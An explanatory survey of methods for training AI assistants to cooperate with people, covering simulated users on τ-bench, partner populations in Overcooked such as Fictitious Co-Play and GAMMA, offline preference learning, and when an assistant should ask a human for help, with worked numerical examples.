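Designers of assistants that communicate in text can use a language model to play the user instead of starting from recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a setup in which one language model receives a description of a task and acts as the person who wants it done, possibly after fine-tuning on real conversations. The assistant sees only the simulated user's messages. At the end, another language model judges whether the assistant has completed the task. In terms of the three designs, the simulated user resembles a clone, but it has learned from the writing of very many people rather than from any particular person.

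Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real ones. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, and both tested existing agents rather than training new ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. The language models that were asked to rate the agent often rated it more generously than people did. If the judge in Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch is also too generous, the assistant would receive reward for work that a real user would not accept. However, that judge would check the result against a written task, which may leave less room for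 leniency than a general rating.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the benchmark's retail tasks. Swapping the language model that played the user changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with real users, simulated ones made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the results. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an assistant that trains with simulated users may serve these groups worst.

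An error in the simulated user can change what the assistant learns to do in training. Suppose an assistant can either act on the user's first message or check the details first. Acting at once gives a reward of 10 if the message is complete and −10 if something is missing, while checking first gives 6 in either case. If simulated users write complete messages 90% of the time, acting at once has an average reward of 8, so the assistant learns to do that. If real users write complete messages only half the time, the average falls to 0, and checking first would have been better. Acting at once is better only if more than 80% of messages are complete, so designers would need to measure that share with real users before trusting the simulation.

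## Training with artificial partners instead of people

Even a rough clone of a person requires recordings of people. Designers can instead train an assistant with artificial partners, which they can produce without observing anyone. They hope that practice with enough different partners will prepare the assistant to work with a person whose real actions were not available during training.

The aim is zero-shot coordination, which means performing well with a person the assistant did not train with. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) applies it to partners that the same training method produced from different random starting points, and uses "ad hoc teamplay" when the partner is a person or comes from a different method. An assistant can pass the narrower test by luck.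 If every agent that a method produces happens to circle the kitchen clockwise, the agents will work well together but bump into a person who goes the other way.

### Why self-play settles on one convention

Suppose two walkers meet in a corridor. Each can keep to their own left or their own right. If both make the same choice, they pass each other and earn 1. Otherwise they bump into each other and earn nothing:

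| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

In self-play, one training run may settle on the left and another on the right because of small random differences at the start. Each agent then earns a perfect score with copies of itself, but the two bump into each other every time they meet.

Neither agent had a reason to learn the other convention. Once both copies of an agent keep left, a copy that tries keeping right on its own loses reward, so it stops trying. Jha and colleagues contrast this with competitive games, where each player keeps facing new strategies because its opponent gains by exploiting it.

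Training a group of agents together doesn't solve the problem either. Agents rewarded for cooperating with each other tend to end up playing the same way (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*).

### Fictitious Co-Play step by step

Strouse and colleagues therefore trained the partners separately. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. The first three steps build a partner population, and the last two train the assistant:

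1. Train 32 agents in self-play for a billion steps each, starting each one from different random network values.
2. Save a copy of every agent at regular intervals.
3. Keep three copies of each agent: the untrained one, the finished one, and the one that scored closest to half of the finished agent's reward.
4. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning.
5. Train the assistant with a random member of this population in each episode.

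The assistant learns a best response to the population as a whole, which means that it maximises

J(π_C) = average over all partners π_i of S(π_i, π_C)

where π_C is the assistant's policy and S is the score the two achieve together.

In the corridor, suppose half the population keeps left and half keeps right. An assistant that always keeps left earns 0.5 on average, while one that watches the partner's first steps and copies them can earn nearly 1. Training therefore rewards the assistant for watching, which it can do because its network has a memory of earlier steps. Freezing the partners also matters, because partners that were still learning could adapt to the assistant, and it would then not need to watch them.

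The saved copies add partners of different skill at no extra training cost. To find out how much they help, Strouse and colleagues trained assistants with different populations and counted deliveries per game in five kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked:

| Population used in training | Deliveries with a clone of people | Deliveries with untrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
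| Finished agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and earlier copies | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Earlier copies and varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

When trained without the earlier copies, the assistant made fewer than half as many deliveries with the clone and hardly any with untrained agents. This is probably because finished agents never dawdle or stand in the way, so an assistant trained only with them may wait for an onion that a finished agent would already have brought. People in the study described below spent little of their time moving, which is normal for an untrained copy but unusual for a finished agent.

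The number of agents had a smaller effect. With the clone as partner, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32. The further rise to 10.8 with 128 agents is within the variation between runs.

### A study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States for an online study. Each person played 20 one-minute games with different assistants and earned ten cents for every dish the team served. After every second game, participants compared their last two partners. The study tested Fictitious Co-Play against self-play, a group of 32 agents that trained together, and the method of Carroll and colleagues, which trains an assistant with a model that imitates people.

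Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play assistant delivered the most dishes on average (p < 0.001 against each alternative), and in every kitchen they did about as well as the others or better. The clone-trained assistant did better than the self-play one. Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play assistant to each of the others, although the preference over the clone-trained one was only just significant (p = 0.047).

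The game recordings suggest why this assistant did well. It moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other assistant, so it probably got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, with 55.5% of its use going to the pot it used more. The other assistants strongly favoured one pot.

The result suggested that designers could do without human recordings, which are expensive and can raise privacy concerns.

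### Partners with rewards of their own

The 96 partners differ in habits and skill, but their training rewards all of them for serving soup. In *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the partner instead maximises a hidden reward R_w, which can differ from the task reward R_t that the assistant maximises. The two train together, and the aim is an equilibrium in which neither could increase its own reward by changing its policy alone.

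For example, a partner could earn points for leaving onions on the counter instead of putting them in the pot. The assistant still earns its reward from soup, so it learns to collect the onions and cook them.

The paper shows that a suitable hidden reward can produce any human policy that is consistent and doesn't adapt to the assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many rewards can explain the same policy. This makes it hard to infer what a person wants, but it is useful for building practice partners. A partner that leaves onions on the counter gives the assistant the same practice whether it is rewarded for tidy rows or penalised for using pots.

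However, the result only shows that a suitable reward exists. Designers still have to choose which hidden rewards to use in training. If every hidden reward concerns onions, the assistant may never train with a partner that hoards plates.

### Partners from a generative model

Another way to extend a population is to generate new partners from the ones it already contains. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, call their version GAMMA. It works as follows:

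1. Record games between members of a population, or between people.
2. Train one network, the encoder, to compress each recording into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the player's style.
3. Train a second network, the decoder, to predict the player's next action from z and what has happened so far.
4. At the start of each training episode, draw new values for z at random and let the decoder play the partner they describe.
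5. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning with these partners.

The two networks form a variational autoencoder, which also keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve so that random draws are likely to represent plausible players. If one value of z represents a cook who passes onions across the counter and another a cook who carries them around it, a value in between may represent a cook who does some of each. The assistant can therefore practise with partners that no one trained individually.

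If some human recordings are available, Liang and colleagues first adjust both networks to fit them. They then encode the recordings, average the resulting values of z and draw new partners from near that average. The model learns to play in many situations from the simulated games, and practises most with partners whose styles are close to those in the human games.

A study with 80 people used Counter Circuit, one of the five usual kitchens, and a harder new kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, an assistant trained directly with the best simulated population scored 64, while one trained with partners generated from that population scored 88.

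The generated partners were only as varied as the games used to train the generator. One of the population methods, CoMeDi, looks for agents that play badly with each other's conventions but avoids agents that could ruin each other's games. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin each other's games, so CoMeDi's population never used tomatoes. Partners from the generator trained on this population never used them either. The assistant trained with these partners played badly with people, though still better than one trained directly with the population.

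*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) presents GOAT, which searches a generative model for partners that the assistant handles badly and trains the assistant with them. An unrestricted search might find partners that sabotage the game by refusing to cook. GOAT keeps the generative model fixed, so the search can only find ways of playing that the model can already produce. The paper reports the best results yet with real people in Overcooked.

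### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens and kept a single partner. Their assistant, which they call Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains in self-play, but in each episode it faces a different layout. In place of an average over partners, it maximises an average over environments m:

J(π_C) = average over all environments m of S(π_C, π_C, m)

Jha and colleagues argue that training across many kitchens helps the assistant work with new partners, even though it only ever plays with itself, because constant change prevents it from memorising a routine. In one kitchen, it can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button. Across millions of kitchens, it has to learn that onions go into pots and that it should keep out of the other cook's way, which also helps with a new partner.

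The first test of this was a simple game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward when they stand on different green squares. In the standard layout, both squares are equally far away, so the agents have to settle which square each will take. Self-play agents from separate training runs often failed to. Fictitious Co-Play did better in this layout, but failed when the starting positions or squares moved. The agent that had trained in many layouts did well with unfamiliar partners in both the standard and the changed layouts, even though it had never seen the standard one.

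For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained each method for 3 billion steps, then tested its agents in 100 new kitchens with partners they had not trained with. The Fictitious Co-Play agents scored no points, and neither did agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a network to predict what the partner will do. The cross-environment agents did significantly better than all the single-kitchen methods.

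Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens. The single-kitchen assistants had trained in the kitchen where they played, but the basic cross-environment assistant had trained in neither. It still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T.

### Whether the population covers what people do

The argument for training with artificial partners is that an assistant that responds well to them should also respond well to a person. This depends on the population of partners covering the conventions that people use, the assistant recognising within a few steps what kind of partner it has, and the reward it trained on being the one that matters to the person.

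Coverage is partly a matter of numbers. Suppose a convention that people use appears in one self-play run in ten. The probability that all 32 runs miss it is

0.9³² ≈ 0.03

If a behaviour appears in one self-play run in a hundred, 32 runs will miss it with probability 0.72, and 128 runs with probability 0.28. If self-play never produces the behaviour, more runs won't help.

This makes the levelling-off at 32 agents hard to interpret. The population may have covered everything that mattered in those five kitchens, or it may have lacked something that more self-play runs could not supply. Larger tasks make the problem worse because conventions combine. Ten independent choices between two conventions give 1,024 combinations, and Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games may need an unrealistically large population.

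Generated partners can fill gaps between known styles, and hidden rewards can add behaviour that a partner rewarded only for delivering soup would never show. Neither method guarantees that the partners will behave like people. Only tests with people, or recordings of them, can show whether they do.

### Human data and simulated partners in the same game

Strouse and colleagues found that an assistant worked better with people after training with a simulated population than after training with a model that imitates people. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in their harder kitchen, where the assistant trained with an imitation model beat every assistant trained directly with a simulated population. Both teams tested their assistants with real people in Overcooked, so the difference needs explaining.

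Part of the difference may come from how much effort each team put into the method that did worse. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of this data, about 6,000 actions per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues trained their clones on about 18,000. The clones seem to have been of similar quality overall, better in three kitchens and worse in two, including Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues describe a Fictitious Co-Play population of only 8 agents. In the tests of Strouse and colleagues, a population of that size led to 9.1 deliveries, compared with 10.6 for 32 agents.

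The tasks also differed. When a task has two recipes and more ways to divide the work, self-play is more likely to miss what people do, so even a few recordings can add a lot. The amount of human data matters too. In the two-player Hanabi tests of Dizdarević and colleagues, training with a clone outperformed the best method without human data only when the clone learned from all the recorded games.

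In the study by Liang and colleagues, the best assistant used both simulated games and human recordings. Trained with partners drawn from near the human average, it beat the strongest existing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder kitchen. The strongest existing method scored at least 64 in the harder kitchen, so the combined assistant must have scored about 91 or more. An assistant trained with generated partners but no human data scored 88 there, so the human recordings may have added only a little. A generative model trained on the human recordings alone improved on the ordinary clone in only one of the two kitchens.

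Human data therefore isn't necessary for learning to coordinate in these games, but it helps when the simulated partners don't reproduce something people do. An assistant might do well with a few dozen recordings of people if it also trains with many simulated partners.

### Recognising the partner in time

A population of artificial partners that covers every convention is useful only if the assistant can tell which convention its partner is following. In the corridor, suppose a walker who means to pass on the left drifts left at each step with probability 0.8, and one who means to pass on the right drifts left with probability 0.2. If both kinds of walker are equally common, one step to the left raises the assistant's estimate of the probability that the walker means to pass on the left from 0.5 to 0.8, and three in a row raise it to 0.98.

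If the assistant has to commit after seeing one step, it chooses correctly 80% of the time. If it waits for three steps and follows the majority, it is correct about 90% of the time. This short delay matters little in a game of 300 steps, but in a narrow corridor the walkers may collide before the assistant has seen enough.

Jha and colleagues' simple game gives a rough measure of this loss. A perfect partner would reach a green square in three steps and earn 191 of 200 possible points. The cross-environment agent earned about 186 with unfamiliar agents. Each step of delay loses 3 points, so the gap corresponds to an average delay of less than two steps. Failing to coordinate throughout one game in 60 would produce the same gap, so the average could also hide rare failures.

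There is less evidence about recognising people. One participant in the study by Liang and colleagues began putting onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the assistant started to do the same. Participants also described the assistants trained with generated partners as more consistent than the others. Liang and colleagues suspect that the others behaved erratically because people did things that never happened in training. If so, those assistants failed because their training partners lacked those ways of playing, and observing people for longer wouldn't have helped.

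Conventions also differ in how soon the assistant can observe them. A cook who circles the kitchen clockwise reveals this in her first few steps, but her choice between onion and tomato soup may stay hidden until she picks up an ingredient. By then, the assistant may already have put the wrong ingredient in the pot. A person may also change her convention after seeing what the assistant does, which frozen partners never do.

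### What a known reward leaves out

In the training objectives above, the partners or the kitchens change from episode to episode, but the assistant's reward function stays the same. Strouse and colleagues say that Fictitious Co-Play needs "a known and fixed reward function" and that their agents are not designed to infer human preferences in general. The environments of Jha and colleagues also share one reward function. In assistance-game terms, the designer gives the assistant θ, so it only has to learn how to coordinate.

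Suppose a person likes to put the soup on plates herself. If the assistant leaves the plates to her, the team serves 9 soups. If it does the plating, the team serves 10. To her, each soup is worth 1 and doing the plating is worth 3:

| What the assistant does | Soups served | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plating to her | 9 | 12 |
| Does the plating | 10 | 10 |

An assistant trained to maximise the number of soups served will do the plating itself, even when its human partner loves plating. It may have practised with a hundred such partners and may recognise her habit, but it uses this knowledge to serve more soups. Hidden-Utility Self-Play has the same limit. The assistant learns to predict and work around the unusual behaviour of partners with hidden rewards, but its own objective does not include those rewards.

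Studies with people suggest that scores don't fully capture which assistants people prefer. In the study by Jha and colleagues, people scored more points with E3T but gave better ratings to the cross-environment assistants. They rated the version with extra training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. They found the basic version the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an assistant that adapts to people may score lower when those people choose a poor strategy. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, participants significantly preferred the clone-trained assistant to one from the group that trained together, although their teams delivered about as many dishes with either.

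In both cases, people cared about something the score did not measure. Better coverage would not teach an assistant to provide what they cared about, because training would still reward only the score.

Training with artificial partners can include learning their goals. In the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant had to infer the simulated builder's blueprint. Such a method requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. Designers can collect house blueprints, but they may not know in advance that some cooks enjoy plating.

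### Adding preferences without live interaction

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI*, reintroduce the missing human preferences. In practice, people usually give only a little feedback about their preferences, and they can't play with the assistant while it trains. The feedback is therefore offline, meaning it comes from a fixed collection. But the assistant learns online, so its behaviour keeps changing and leads to situations the collection doesn't contain.

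This mismatch can make learned preferences misleading. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) describes the general problem that a reward function fitted to stored comparisons may fail when the learner's behaviour moves away from the stored data. Suppose a person compares stored clips and always prefers the assistant to pass onions across the counter rather than carry them around it. The assistant then practises with a partner that stands still. If the assistant is still rewarded for every onion it puts on the counter, it may build a pile that nobody uses. The person could not object to such a pile because none of the clips showed one.

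An assistant trained only on the stored data may learn to please the people in the recordings and forget how to work with anyone else. Jha and colleagues saw a comparable loss when they gave their cross-environment assistant another 100 million training steps in a single kitchen. Its results with new partners improved in that kitchen but got worse in unfamiliar ones.

Ma and colleagues alternate between the two kinds of learning:

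1. In the preference phase, the assistant learns from the fixed collection of human feedback.
2. In the recovery phase, it trains online to regain its ability to cooperate in varied situations.
3. The two phases repeat, so that neither kind of learning erases the other.

No person takes part in the online phase, so the assistant's partners must be simulated. The framework builds on existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Ma and colleagues tested it on a benchmark based on Overcooked and report strong performance across different preference styles and cooperative situations.

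The balance between the phases matters whenever preferences and the task score conflict. In the plating example, suppose the overall training amounts to maximising

soups + w × value of plating to her

Leaving the plates to her is worth 9 + 3w and doing the plating is worth 10, so the assistant leaves them to her only if w is greater than 1/3. If the recovery phase rewards only soup and dominates training, the assistant will go back to plating. If the preference phase dominates, the assistant may respect her wish but cooperate badly with a person who behaves unlike anyone in the data.

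*O-MAPL* avoids this conflict by using no task reward. It learns the policies of a whole team directly from comparisons of recorded behaviour, without fitting a separate reward function first. Its tests used simulated battles and robots, with preferences from fixed rules or a language model. It controls every member of the team, so it doesn't have to recover the ability to work with a stranger.

A fixed collection also limits whose preferences the assistant can learn. If most people in it enjoy plating, the assistant may leave the plating to someone who hates it. Her preferences may also change as she gets used to working with the assistant. The assistant has to watch what she does or ask her what she wants, because simulated partners can't reveal this and feedback from other people is at best a guess about her.

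## Deciding when and what to ask the human

Every question takes some of the person's time, and a badly timed one also interrupts her work. An assistant that can ask only a few questions has to work out which ones would improve its help and when to ask them.

### Four kinds of request

| Request | What the answer reveals | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| An action: "What would you do here?" | Her action in that state | One decision, but she has to be there or picture the situation |
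| A full demonstration: "Show me how you do it" | Her actions in every state along the way, including ones the assistant would not have thought to ask about | A whole episode of work, and the skill to do the task |
| A comparison: "Which of these two is better?" | Which behaviour she prefers, even if she could perform neither | The time to watch both |
| A verbal answer: "What are you trying to do?" | Her goal, as she describes it | A sentence or two, if she can put the goal into words |

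A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information. In the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If all were equally likely, the assistant would need at least 1,329 comparisons to identify the one the person wanted, even if she never made a mistake. A description such as "a brick cottage with two floors" would rule out most of the houses at once.

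A verbal answer from the human can also cover situations that haven't come up yet. If she says "no nuts", that applies to every recipe, whereas cooking one nut-free recipe doesn't show that she left the nuts out on purpose. But the assistant has to translate her words into a reward, and she may not mention what seems obvious to her.

### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the difference between two expected rewards:

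value = expected reward after the answer − expected reward now

In both cases, the assistant takes the best action given what it believes at that point. The question is worth nothing if no possible answer would change what the assistant does.

Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.5, coffee with probability 0.3 and cocoa with probability 0.2. The right drink gives a reward of 10 and a wrong one gives 0. An assistant that acts now should make tea, which is worth 5 on average. It could also ask one of four questions first:

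| Question | Expected reward after the answer | Value | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you like? | 10 | 5 | 1.49 bits |
| Is it tea? | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Is it coffee? | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7.14 = 8 | 3 | 0.88 bits |
| Is it cocoa? | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6.25 = 7 | 2 | 0.72 bits |

If she says it isn't tea, the probability of coffee rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so making coffee is worth 6. The other rows are calculated the same way. The last column shows how much the answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty on average, measured by the entropy −Σ p log₂ p.

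Asking about tea provides more information than asking about coffee, but the two questions are worth the same. Information and usefulness can differ much more than this. Suppose the person makes her own drink and only needs the assistant to heat water for tea or coffee, or milk for cocoa. Without asking anything, the assistant can heat water for an expected reward of 8. "Is it tea?" still provides a full bit, but it is worth nothing because the assistant will heat water whatever she says. "Is it cocoa?" provides less information but raises the expected reward to 10.

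Information matters more when the assistant can ask a follow-up question. In the original example, an assistant that asks about tea first and, if the answer is no, then asks about coffee needs 1.5 questions on average to learn the drink. Asking in the opposite order takes 1.7. With a penalty of 1 per question, asking about tea first is better by 0.2, although the two questions are equally valuable when the assistant can ask only one.

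The calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of asking about tea falls from 3 to 2.2.

### Spending a budget of action queries

Researchers have studied the timing of questions mostly in imitation learning, where an expert is on call and the learner can ask what she would do. The best-known method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and others introduced in 2011. It addresses the problem that a clone's small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover:

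1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

The expert's answers therefore cover the situations that the learner's mistakes create. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) review the theory behind such methods in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If a learner has an error rate of ε in the states that the expert visits, its errors over an episode of T steps can add up to as much as T²ε. A better training scheme lowers this limit to Tε in environments where the learner can more or less recover from a mistake. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the first limit is 10 errors and the second is 0.1.

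DAgger doesn't limit how many questions it asks, so later methods try to ask only useful ones. According to a 2014 result by Judah and others, cited by Cohen and colleagues, a learner that watches complete episodes needs on the order of T³/ε labelled actions, while one that chooses its questions needs on the order of T log(T³/ε). With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million labels versus about 1,800. The result assumes that the expert is almost deterministic and that her policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from limited data.

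The methods differ in what prompts a question:

- One trains a second model to predict the learner's error and asks when the prediction exceeds a threshold.
- Another trains several copies of the learner and hands control to the expert when they disagree.
- A third looks for the states where the learner has the most value at risk.
- A fourth starts asking when the predicted error passes a high threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. This takes more questions in total but interrupts the expert less often.

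According to Cohen and colleagues, the experiments with these methods found that the learners needed few labels and lost little performance.

When deciding whether to ask, an assistant should consider how much a mistake would matter as well as how likely it is. Suppose it has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong mug, which would do 10 units of harm, and a 2% chance of choosing the wrong medicine, which would do 1,000. Asking prevents an average of 3 units of harm for the mug and 20 for the medicine. If an interruption does 5 units of harm, the assistant should ask only about the medicine, even though it is much surer of that choice.

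With a fixed budget, each question also uses up a chance to ask later. Suppose an assistant can ask ten questions over 100 decisions. A question would save 20 points at ten of these decisions, spread at random, and 1 point at each of the others. If the assistant asks at the first ten decisions, as it would if it spent an access budget in the earliest episodes, it saves 29 points on average. If it asks only at the ten decisions where a question saves 20 points, it saves 200, but early in training it may not be able to recognise those decisions.

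### When a mistake can't be undone

The methods above assume that the environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. An assistant in someone's home has no such reset, so it may need to ask the human before it has seen the consequences of a mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with a small example why trial and error fails here. An agent receives a reward of 1 each time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap where it receives 0 forever. In a second environment, the roles of a and b are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by risking the trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result. Under an assumption about the real environment, a reinforcement learner that is certain to become optimal in the long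 run in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

A mentor offers a way out because she already knows which actions are safe. Three lines of work prove what a learner can achieve if it may defer to her. The third is *Avoiding Catastrophe*, short for *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024):

| Work | Assumption about the mentor | How often the learner asks | Guarantee |
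|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | She never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε | On the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total | Reward approaches that of the best policy as γ approaches 1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Her policy is on a known list, which may be infinite | With a probability that falls to 0 | A limit on the probability of any event that would be unlikely if she were in control |
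| *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Her policy is fixed but may not be the best | On a share of steps that falls to 0 | The learner avoids catastrophe almost as well as she does |

In Kosoy's method, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor acts. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from what she does.

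The agent can do better than its mentor. If no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random meets the assumption, and the agent must still approach the best possible reward. To do so, it needs to observe the reward, which only the human knows in an assistance game.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. With N hypotheses, the bound on lost reward includes a factor of about N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − γ. Leaving out the other factors, an agent with 100 hypotheses would have to plan over more than about a trillion steps before the bound ruled out a total loss. The agent may do much better than the bound in practice.

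*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to an unknown reward, so the agent learns from the mentor's actions both what is safe and what she wants. This requires a stronger assumption about her. She has to choose good actions often enough for her behaviour to reveal the goal, though she need not be perfect. Someone who fits the Boltzmann model would meet this requirement. The theory also allows for "corrupt" states in which her actions stop being a useful signal.

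Cohen and colleagues' learner uses no rewards and only imitates a human mentor. It keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking the mentor to act. Suppose one model gives the mentor a probability of 0.8 of going left and 0.2 of going right, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.2. It never asks if the models agree, and always asks if one is certain of left and the other of right.

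They tried this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee chose restaurants for three clients. For each request, she made four random choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that suited the client. The learner started with 531,441 possible models of her. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching his taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked her about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. A client needed a restaurant on about three steps in eight, so the learner referred roughly 4% of requests to her. The employee's real policy was one of the learner's starting models, but a real person's might not be.

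*Avoiding Catastrophe* scores each step by the probability that no catastrophe occurs, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a small constant risk is unacceptable under this measure. If each step is 99.9% safe, the agent avoids catastrophe with probability 0.37 over 1,000 steps and 0.00005 over 10,000.

The risk per step therefore has to keep falling while the agent asks less and less often. This is possible if what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, because it then needs to ask only in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the agent asks unless it has already asked about a situation within 0.01. It will never need more than 100 questions, however long it runs. If two such numbers describe a situation, the limit rises to around 10,000, so the agent may have to ask a huge number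 of questions when situations vary in many ways. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states, in environments where some errors are permanent.

These guarantees suit some assistants better than others, because all three methods need a mentor who is available whenever the learner wants to ask and who can take over the learner's job. An employee can choose a restaurant in the learner's place, but a person guiding a peg with one robot arm can't also take over the arm that holds the plate. The assistant would have to ask her for something other than an action.

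### Choosing comparisons in batches

A person can compare clips without taking over, but many pairs of clips give the assistant little information. Experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements that together reveal as much as possible. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applies it to preference comparisons.

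They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The assistant has to learn the weights. For each pair of clips, let x be the difference between their feature totals. The assistant adds up what it has asked so far in a matrix:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small starting value. A larger determinant of V means that a smaller range of weights remains plausible. A D-optimal design is the set of questions that maximises this determinant.

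Suppose the features are speed and quietness, λ is 1, and the assistant has asked about one pair of clips that differ by 2 in speed. The determinant is now 5, and the assistant can choose between three further questions:

| Next pair | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|
| Differs by 2 in quietness | 25 |
| Differs by 2 in speed, as before | 9 |
| Differs by 0.5 in quietness | 6.25 |

Asking about a clear difference in quietness is best, because the assistant knows nothing yet about how much the person values quietness. But repeating the question about speed is better than asking about a difference in quietness so small that the person would be close to guessing.

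The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights at random from those that are still plausible, and train a policy that would be best for them.
2. Run this policy and the policy that looks best so far, and store the resulting pair of clips without asking anything.
3. Repeat until asking about all the stored pairs would increase the determinant by a set proportion.
4. Pick questions one at a time, always choosing the pair that raises the determinant most. Stop once they achieve as much as asking about every pair once.
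5. Put the chosen questions to the person together, update the weights and start again.

The person can answer a whole batch in one sitting, or several people could share a batch. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in rounds adds roughly the same number of batches.

The total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round goes to zero. But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm with regret this low must ask a number of questions proportional to the number of rounds, so the saving in questions is not guaranteed.

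The method was tested on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A program answered the questions using the true reward. Over 10 runs, the method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The simplest version of the algorithm used at most 150 comparisons, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looked up the reward about 4.9 million times. The version that chose questions by design performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the other versions.

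Balancing a pole is an easy task, and real people may not answer as the formula predicts. The criterion also doesn't consider how predictable an answer is. If one clip's reward is 6 units higher than the other's, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the person's choice with probability 0.998, so the AI learns almost nothing from her answer. The pair can still raise the determinant a lot, because the two clips' features differ greatly.

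In a shared task, the second step also needs a person's actions, real or imagined, for every new clip.

### Choosing comparisons from recordings

An assistant can ask about old clips instead of making new ones. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) select pairs of clips to ask about from a fixed set of recordings, then train a policy on the same recordings with the learned reward. If the recordings show a person and an assistant working together, the clips contain the person's real actions.

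To find good questions, the method trains several reward networks on the answers so far and looks for pairs of clips on which they disagree. Shin and colleagues compare two ways to measure this. The first, called disagreement, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that prefer one clip, so it is highest when the networks are evenly split. The second, information gain, also takes into account how confident each network is.

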